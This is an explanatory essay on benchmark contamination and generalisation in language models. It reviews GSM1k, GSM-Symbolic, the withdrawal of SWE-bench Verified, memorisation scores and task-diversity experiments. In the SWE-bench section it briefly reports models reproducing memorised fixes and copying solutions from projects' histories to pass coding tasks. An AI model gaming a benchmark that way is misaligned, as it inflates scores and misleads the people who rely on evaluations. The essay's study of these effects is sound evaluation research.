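- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

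The most affected models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and France's Mistral models did better on the old set. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. A loss of one or two points could be due to chance, since a model that solves 80% of such problems can easily score three points apart on two tests of about 1,200 problems each by chance alone.

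A model with an inflated score could still have real skill. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no loss, and it seems unlikely that the company had filtered the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if the test has leaked into its training data.

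Testing on fresh problems can show that a score is inflated, but not why. The developer may have trained on the test, collected data that closely resembled it, or picked the version of the model that happened to score best on it. Fresh problems also stop being useful once they are public, so Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k at first.

### Altering numbers and conditions

Altering existing problems takes much less work than writing new ones. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. A template for Natalia's problem might allow any even number of clips in April, so that the answer is always a whole number. Each model is scored on the 50 resulting sets of 100 problems, and these scores are compared with its score on the original 100. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% on the original problems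 to an average of 79.1% on the new versions, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%.

A score on 100 problems can easily be off by six points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact. Their critics account for its uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are then not statistically significant. The re-evaluation also found a significant drop in only eight of 20 models. *GSM-Symbolic* is therefore weak evidence that models in general had memorised GSM8K, though some probably had.

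Its largest effects came from adding irrelevant details to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on problems like this, and OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the models tested, scored 77.4%. A model could be this easy to distract without ever having seen GSM8K, so the result is a poor test of memorisation.

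Changing the numbers is a limited test because it can also change the difficulty, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out. In the problem about 2²⁴, n has to divide 24, so the answers are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24. If the exponent is 23, which is prime, the only answer is n = 23 and the problem is easier. If the exponent is 60, there are 11 values to find.

Wrong answers help to separate recall from other errors. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes changing one number in problems that a model has already solved. For example, a problem might ask for total sales over April and May, where May's sales are half of April's. If April's sales change from 48 to 50, the right total changes from 72 to 75. A model that still answers 72 is probably repeating what it memorised, while one that answers 74 has more likely made a slip.

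The age of a problem gives another clue. *AlgoBench* (2026) compares GPT-4o's results on original and altered programming problems by year of publication.

| Published | Original problems | Altered problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 points |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 points |

GPT-4o's score on altered problems barely depends on their age, while its score on the originals falls by almost 19 points from older to newer problems. This is what one would expect if it had memorised many of the older ones. The gap that remains in 2024 probably exists because the altered problems are harder, so not all of the gap between the two scores should be attributed to memorisation.

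### Problems published after training

Problems from a contest held after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data, so they provide the simplest strong test for memorisation. Recent models do well on such problems. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 97.6% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 (*Claude Mythos Preview*, a page of an online guide to Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026). The contest has only six problems, but a gap of 55 points is hard to attribute to luck, and memorised answers cannot explain it.

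Tests with altered problems support the same conclusion. According to *Section 6* of the same guide, Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and 85.1% on rewritten ones. Every other model in the comparison also did better on the rewritten set. Anthropic left out results on another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of the images were in its training data and it could not write new questions of equal difficulty.

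Testing a model on problems published after its training data was collected has limits. New contest problems often resemble old ones, so success on them shows only that a model can solve new problems of a familiar kind. Difficulty varies from year to year. The problems are also useful for this test only for a short time, because AIME 2025 will be in the training data of most later models.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

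SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark spoiled partly by contamination. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug description and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Model developers routinely reported their scores until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that everyone stop.

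OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that version 4.1 of the software might have added it, a detail from the project's release notes.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given each task and its original fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model rated how much specific information each answer contained, and a further check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given the fix away. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised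 their scores.

The other fault was in the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests were too specific, for example requiring a particular name for a new function. Contamination and bad tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the required name, while a model that works out its own correct fix has to guess it.

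The audit implies a rough ceiling of 83.6%, the score of a model that solved every task except the 82 or so whose flaws OpenAI thought made them extremely difficult or impossible. Two months later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Anthropic expected people to suspect memorisation, so it had a version of Claude compare each fix with the original and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it, disregarding similarities that any competent programmer would produce (see *SWE-bench*, another page of the guide). Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious tasks.

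This is good evidence that its lead was real, but weaker evidence that its 93.9% score was. The check looks for copied code and comments, and would probably miss a model that had only read the release notes, as GPT-5.2 apparently had. Stronger models may also be better at guessing what a project's programmers would want, which is useful but not what the benchmark was meant to measure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases there. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at release, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cautions that some of that gap reflects longer and harder tasks. OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation too, after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark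 because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### A score for memorisation

Researchers who control the training set can measure memorisation more precisely. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ava says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights, then Ava is the knight and Ben the knave. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, the answer reverses. A program can make such changes and work out the new answer.

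Their memorisation score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model solves, and consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of the 90 after the change, its consistency is 40/90, or 0.44, and its score is 0.9 × 0.56, or 0.5. A model that keeps 81 of its 90 scores only 0.09. But a model that solves five puzzles and loses them all scores 0.05, so a low score is a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

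Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight. The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. As training went on, the models memorised more puzzles, but they also solved more new ones, including puzzles with numbers of people they had not trained on. They also became less likely to fail a changed version of a training puzzle they had solved.

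A model's memorisation score can rise while it also solves more puzzles robustly. Suppose that early in training a model solves 30 of 100 puzzles but fails 24 of those 30 when they are changed. Its score is 0.24, and it solves six puzzles robustly. Later it solves 95 and fails 57 of them when they are changed. Its score has risen to 0.57, but the share of failures has dropped from 80% to 60%, and it now solves 38 puzzles robustly.

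After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. About 10²⁴ such puzzles are possible, so stored answers cannot explain the improvement. The experiment does not show that memorising puzzles caused the skill, since longer training could have produced both the memorisation and the skill.

The memorisation score also depends on how the puzzle is changed. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, Llama's score rose to about 0.8. They suspect that the model associates knights with honesty, in which case the higher score partly measures that association.

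### Why rare cases need memorising

Memorisation and skill may do more than grow side by side. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model often cannot generalise as well as possible without memorising. He defines how far a model has memorised a training example as

P(right on the example after training on all the data) − P(right on it after training on everything else).

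If a model gets an example right 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time without training on it, the difference is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorised when the difference exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

He starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning a few common types of case and a great many rare ones. For example, thousands of arithmetic problems about bakeries may mention a dozen, and perhaps one mentions a baker's dozen, which is 13. The model can't learn that from ordinary dozens, so it has to memorise the single example. If baker's dozens turn up again in the test, having memorised that example helps. Other single examples will be oddities or errors that never recur, but the model can't tell the two kinds apart from one example each, so it does best to memorise both.

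The cost of refusing to memorise can be large. Feldman shows that, under his assumptions,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong),

where τ depends on how the frequencies are distributed. He considers 50,000 training examples from 50,000 types of case, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten possible labels, a model that doesn't memorise these examples makes about seven points more errors, on top of a minimum of about 15%.

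Experiments support the idea, mainly for classification. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that memorising certain training examples made image recognition models markedly more accurate on similar-looking test images. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, the first test of the theory on language tasks was *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which gave it further support. The survey adds that it is unclear how well the theory's assumptions fit typical datasets, and that memorising does harm when many labels are wrong.

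Feldman's result means that finding memorised examples in a model is not evidence against its skill. But he defines memorisation differently from Xie and colleagues. If a model learns what a baker's dozen is from one problem and uses that fact in new ones, it has memorised the problem by Feldman's definition. It has not by Xie's measure, because it still succeeds when the numbers change. Feldman's theory also assumes that all cases of one type share a label, as all photographs of one bird species do. Word problems of one type share a method but seldom an answer. Remembering that a baker's dozen is 13 helps with every problem that mentions one, whereas remembering the answer 72 helps only with the problem about Natalia's clips. The theory therefore gives a reason to memorise rare facts and methods, but not the answers to a test.

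## When varied training problems teach a general rule

Memorising a rare fact helps a model with new problems that use that fact, but a rule covers problems the model has never seen. Suppose a model trains on three versions of Natalia's problem, in which she sells 48, 60 and 90 clips in April. It can get a perfect training score by memorising the answers 72, 90 and 135. With 10,000 versions, it would need to memorise 10,000 answers, or it could learn to multiply April's sales by 1.5. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so a larger collection makes the model more likely to learn the rule.

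A large number of problems is not enough to teach a general rule. In all 10,000 versions, Natalia sells half as many clips in May, so the rule fails when she sells a third as many. Training pushes the model to read the fraction only if the fraction varies. Researchers have studied this most precisely in small models, where they control every training problem.

### Two ways to solve a hidden formula

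Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence follows a hidden formula. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and its target is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + a little random noise.

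The eight weights w define a task. The transformer reads up to 16 inputs with their targets, all from one task, and predicts each target from the pairs before it. The weights are not in its input, so it has to infer them from the examples, like working out the prices of eight products from receipts that give the quantities and a slightly inaccurate total. This is called in-context learning, because the model adapts to the examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

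Raventós and colleagues drew a pool of tasks at random, then built each training sequence by picking a task from the pool and generating new inputs and noise. The largest pool had about a million tasks. In the basic set-up, each model saw 128 million sequences whatever the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more training sequences for each task. The researchers then tested the models on tasks from the pool and on new ones.

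The best solution for tasks from the pool assumes that no other tasks exist. It stores the weights of all M tasks, checks how well each set fits the examples so far, and takes a weighted average. The share of task i in this average is

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / [exp(−E₁ / 2σ²) + … + exp(−E_M / 2σ²)],

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i's weights make on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25.

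The best solution for new tasks, ridge regression, ignores the pool. It chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors on the examples) + σ² × (w₁² + … + w₈²).

The second term stops the weights from growing large on thin evidence.

A version with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the pool has only two tasks, with weights 1 and −1, and the model is given a new task with weight 0.5. For simplicity, every input is 1 and every target is exactly 0.5.

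| Examples seen | Weight estimated from the pool | Weight estimated by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

With more evidence, the pool solution only puts more probability on the wrong weight. But if the new task's weight had been 1, the pool solution would have reached it after one example, while ridge regression's estimate would still have been 0.8.

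### The diversity threshold

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformers did as well as possible on those tasks but badly on new ones, as if every task came from the pool. With larger pools, their predictions became less like this and more like those of ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, they matched ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two pool tasks.

This change in error is gradual, but the effect of extra training reverses at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. At each pool size, Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of training sequences without adding any tasks. Below the threshold, the extra training brought the model closer to the pool solution and made it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression.

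At that size, storing the pool would still have given a lower training loss than the solution the models learned. To test whether the models had stored the pool imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored task in the pool solution by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, but the transformers still did better than this blurred version.

The threshold of 16,384 tasks depends on the setup. A smaller transformer made the switch somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from eight to 16 and then to 32. This increase is mild, given that the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

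### Why the balance tips

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the effect in three settings, including regression, and proposed an explanation. They treat training as a contest between storing the tasks and learning the general solution. The logarithm of the odds in favour of storing is

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with storing, and ΔK is how much more complex storing is. The constants γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each solution needs and measured the size of the smallest file.

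Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler general solution wins. As training continues, the lower loss from storing counts for more. A larger pool makes storing more complex, which delays the switch. Setting the formula to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would make the general solution last four times as long. With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, even for pool sizes and training lengths that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit it.

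Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues on one point, the effect of longer training. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to ridge regression, and the threshold did not move when they trained four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly back towards storing the training problems, even with very large pools. Their evidence comes from a simpler setting, in which the model sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the mix of types. If they are right, the threshold only marks the pool size beyond which the drift takes impractically long, which would still be good enough for a developer who stops training in time.

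Larger networks store training tasks more easily. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks stored more. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small transformer raised the number of training tasks it needed before it generalised, although widening their bigger transformer made no difference. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows both storing and generalising in a simplified mathematical model. The model's error on new tasks rose during training when there were ten training tasks but fell steadily when there were 100.

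### Making thousands of tasks from one set of pictures

Thousands of distinct tasks are hard to collect, so Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, generated them from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each task they replaced every pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels, using the same mixtures for every image in the task, and shuffled the labels. A 6 might be labelled 2 in one task and 9 in another.

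Unlike the wrong label on an upside-down 6, these conflicting labels do no harm, because the transformer first sees other labelled pictures from the same task and can tell from them which label applies. The only thing worth learning is how to compare a new picture with the labelled ones, since everything else changes from task to task.

When trained on few tasks, the transformer stored them all and gained nothing from seeing more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which known task it was facing, but could not handle new ones. It learned new tasks from their examples only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks. A simpler network that saw one picture at a time could store more tasks as it grew, but it never learned new ones because it had no examples from which to work them out.

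The transformer trained on scrambled digits could then learn to classify other kinds of pictures. The table compares its accuracy on a picture after 99 labelled examples with that of an ordinary network that adjusts its parameters after each example. Guessing would give 10%.

| Pictures | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
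| Clothes (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers in photographs (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The learner was trained only on digits and generalises to clothes, but it does poorly on photographs, because 99 examples are too few without some knowledge of what photographs contain. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues preprocessed the pictures with a network already trained on photographs.

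Training often stalled for tens of thousands of steps before the general solution appeared, and adding tasks made the stall longer. Using the same fixed labelling for part of each batch removed the stall. The model first memorised this easy part and then learned the general method, so a little memorising seems to help here.

### Game levels

In reinforcement learning, agents that play games need to train on many levels before they can handle new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for measuring this. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin on the far right. A program generates as many levels as needed, and every agent trained for the same total time, however many levels it had.

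| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The training column barely changes, so a developer who looked only at training levels could not tell the agent trained on 100 levels from the one trained on 16,000. Success on new levels rises smoothly. In a maze game, the gap between training and new levels was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at 128,000. The agent sees just a small patch of the maze around it, so it also has to remember where it has been.

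These results come from the better of two networks. The simpler one, trained on 4,000 levels, succeeded on only 78.4% of new ones. The larger network generalised better here, whereas in the regression experiments extra capacity encouraged memorising. This may be because a CoinRun agent has to recognise obstacles in a picture before it can learn any rule about them, and a weak network does this badly.

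*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In a further experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order, starting again from the first after each failure. They became competent at the first several levels, but changing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the games.

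### Facts stated in several ways

Variety also matters for facts that no rule predicts, such as where a person went to university. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six sentences on birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

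| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could continue the text almost perfectly but could not answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state. The classifier identified the right employer about 2% of the time just after the person's name, but nearly always just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had linked that fact to all the details before it, so a question containing only the name was not enough to retrieve the employer. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier could read all six facts straight after the name.

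Fine-tuning could not repair this afterwards, even with a larger model that had read every biography 1,350 times. Mixing the questions into the first stage of training did much better, reaching 86.6% accuracy with a single biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy for others who had only one. So the variety taught the model a general rule of attaching facts to names.

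### The rule covers what varied

Allen-Zhu and Li also showed that the rule a model learns depends closely on what varies in its training data. They grouped the six sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs, but always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the subject, and the employer before the place of work. The model then predicted the second fact in a pair far better once it had seen the first. It had learned to rely on the fixed order within each pair while ignoring the changing order of the pairs.

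The other experiments have the same limit. In the regression experiments, every new task was another weighted sum, so the results give no reason to expect the transformer to fit a curve. CoinRun's new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. Kirsch and colleagues' learner generalised further, but it still needed pictures of a fixed size with a fixed number of labels. Pang and Wang's model handled unseen functions but failed on those that changed the length of the string, which none of the training functions had done.

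*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe in Banyan, a grid world where an agent combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. More variety of any kind let agents start on a new set of tasks close to the success rate they had reached on the old set. But only variety in the recipes clearly helped them keep their ability at the old tasks while they trained on new ones. When only the map or the objects are new, the agent can reuse an order of steps it has already learned, but a new recipe requires a new order.

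When agents went through ten sets of tasks in a row, a little variety helped them learn each new set, but with a lot of variety their success on new sets levelled off. Their results on old sets kept improving, even without further practice on them.

### Many environments for language models

The closest test in language models is *RLVE*, which used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments. These included filling in Sudoku grids and finding the function with a given derivative. On 2,500 problems from 50 other environments, all four models did better with each larger training collection. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the gain must come from the number of kinds of problem.

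The researchers then took a model that had stopped improving on its original data and trained it on all 400 environments. It gained an average of 3.37 points across six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic, while continuing the original training gained 0.49 points with more than three times the computing. This is clear evidence of a broader benefit, though a small one. The experiment with four collection sizes cannot show a threshold, and it used only one collection of each size, so part of the difference may come from which environments each contained.

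Smaller increases in diversity bring smaller gains. In *Forge* (2026), which trains models on hard optimisation puzzles, training on ten kinds of task gave an out-of-domain score of 53.6, compared with 53.0 for three kinds and the same total amount of data. The 0.6-point difference is very small, though the researchers call the finding striking. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents generalise well to new tasks within one environment, and that training on several environments substantially improves results in other environments.

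Variety in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may matter more. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned on varied solutions and the other on similar ones. Both then received the same reinforcement learning on RLVE's environments. On environments absent from the fine-tuning, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the model fine-tuned on varied solutions. Because the reinforcement learning included these environments, the result shows that early variety helps a model learn from later practice, but it is only limited evidence about wholly new kinds of problem.

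### How far the small-model results carry over

In each of these settings, more kinds of practice helped with new cases, and in the regression and *RLVE* experiments more practice of the same kind could not replace variety. The amount of variety needed differed greatly, however. Five versions of a biography were enough in one experiment, while another took 128,000 mazes. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks, let alone count them. Environments are easier to count, but two of RLVE's 400 may be nearly the same task while two others have nothing in common.

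Unlike large language models, the small models began with random parameters, so they had to learn the general solution during the experiment. Pre-training exposes a language model to many kinds of problem, so a few environments may be enough to strengthen a method it already has. This could explain why the gains in *RLVE* appear with only a handful of environments. It also makes those gains weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates new rules, and they don't show whether thousands of environments would produce general ability.

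A developer can still use the test that revealed the threshold. The memorisation score is based on altered versions of problems the model has already practised, but this test requires keeping whole kinds of problem out of training. The developer trains for longer on the same collection and tracks the model's score on the excluded kinds. If that score falls while the training score rises, the model is probably specialising in the collection, and more practice on it will make the model worse at other kinds of problem. The developer should then stop training earlier or add new kinds of problem.

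## Testing whether a gain carries over to other tasks

Image recognition provided an early example of practice at one kind of task giving little help with a similar one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) asked people and neural networks to name the object in a photograph altered by distortions such as blur, rotation, low contrast and random specks. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or clock. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than people on most of the distortions.

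Geirhos and colleagues then trained a separate network on each of several distortions. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, but the training rarely improved performance on the others and sometimes reduced it. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored only 11% to 14% on that type, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on it.

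### What later work found

The failure was partly due to the strength of the noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise than they did. Rusak and colleagues took a network already trained on ordinary photographs, fine-tuned it with moderate noise on half the pictures, and tested it on a benchmark of 15 distortions. Its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Some of the 15 distortions are themselves noise, so they also scored the others (blur, weather effects and digital faults) separately. Accuracy on those rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, a gain about half as large as the overall one, while accuracy on undistorted photographs stayed at about 76%. The smaller gain may also be slightly overstated, because they chose the noise level that did best on this benchmark.

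Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a way to predict which distortions benefit. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple changes to pictures, such as shifting them sideways or altering their colours. To compare a change with a test distortion, they measured how far each one moves a picture's embedding on average. If the augmentations move it by a₁, a₂ and so on, and the distortion moves it by c, the distance between them is

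the smallest of |a₁ − c|, |a₂ − c|, …

They used the smallest distance rather than the average because a network can learn from a few relevant examples. In one test, they trained a network on a mix of motion-blurred pictures and pictures with impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. The network's error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

For 12 of the 15 distortions, a smaller distance between the training augmentations and the distortion went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. None of the augmentation combinations included motion blur, for example, but those that overlaid shifted copies of a picture prepared the network for it, because the result looks blurred. Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from distortions unlike those in the first. Augmentation methods designed for robustness lost much of their advantage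 on it, though some still beat ordinary training. So leaving the exact test distortions out of training does not guarantee a test of broad robustness, because the training may still include something very similar.

The best recent models are much less narrow. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy across 17 sets of distorted pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models on six new distortions that they had probably not been trained on. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on three of them and about equal on the other three. The weakness that Geirhos and colleagues found was therefore a limit of the networks and training of 2018.

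### What a sound test needs

Eugene Vinitsky, a reinforcement-learning researcher, pointed out in August 2026 that every reinforcement-learning result is implicitly a claim about generalisation. A developer who reports that training raised a score usually wants readers to expect better results on tasks beyond the training problems, and a transfer test checks whether that expectation holds.

Suppose a developer trains a model on school arithmetic and wants to know whether it has also become better at finding faults in software. The model repaired 30 of 100 faulty programs before training and 38 afterwards. The score before training makes a comparison possible, but the gain of eight programs could have several causes.

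An apparent gain on another task can be due to chance. On a test of 100 problems, two equally good models can easily differ by eight problems solved. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the model learns from its own random attempts, so two training runs from the same starting point produce different models. The developer should therefore use larger tests and train several times. Deciding in advance which version of the model to test also helps, since picking the best of ten saved versions makes random variation look like a gain.

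Another possible cause is that the model has learned how to present its answers. Many verifiers give credit for a right answer only if it appears between special markers. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training copies of four small models with a reward for using the markers, whether or not the answer was right. The table shows their scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A score of 1 means every answer matches the reference.

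| Model | Before training | After format-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Qwen2.5 improved enormously without any reward for being right. If the developer had trained it on arithmetic and seen the same rise, it would have looked like spectacular transfer. The fair estimate of transfer is therefore

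(score after real training) − (score after format-only training).

If a format-only copy of the arithmetic model repairs 36 faulty programs, only two of the eight extra repairs remain to be explained.

A third cause is that reinforcement learning of almost any kind may bring out an ability the model already had. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a model that rates answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. Little of the gain in mathematics therefore depended on the mathematics problems. A developer can check for this by training another copy of the model on something unrelated for the same length of time. Training with a verifier, however, brought only limited gains in open-ended chat, whatever the requests were.

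The networks being compared also need the same amount of training. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on two distortions did better than networks trained on one, but the networks trained on two had also trained for twice as long. A network trained for the longer time on uniform noise alone also improved, so the researchers could not attribute the gain to the second distortion.

The developer also needs several target tasks that differ in how closely they resemble the training problems. With only one, the developer can't tell whether the gain reached other tasks in the same field (the fourth of the five levels of success) or other fields (the fifth). Some targets should be tasks the model already does well and nobody expects to improve, because these show what the training has damaged. An average can hide such damage, so the developer should report each score separately.

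### Practice in one environment that weakened the others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, come close to this design for agents. They used four environments in which the agent reads a description of its situation and types an action:

- ALFWorld, with household tasks such as fetching an apple from the fridge
- WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a request
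- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with tasks similar to ALFWorld's but longer and harder

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in all four. The base model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations there and on its own attempts at the household and shopping tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks this model solved after reinforcement learning in the environment on the left. Each result is an average over three training runs and, within each run, over the last four saved versions of the model.

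| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
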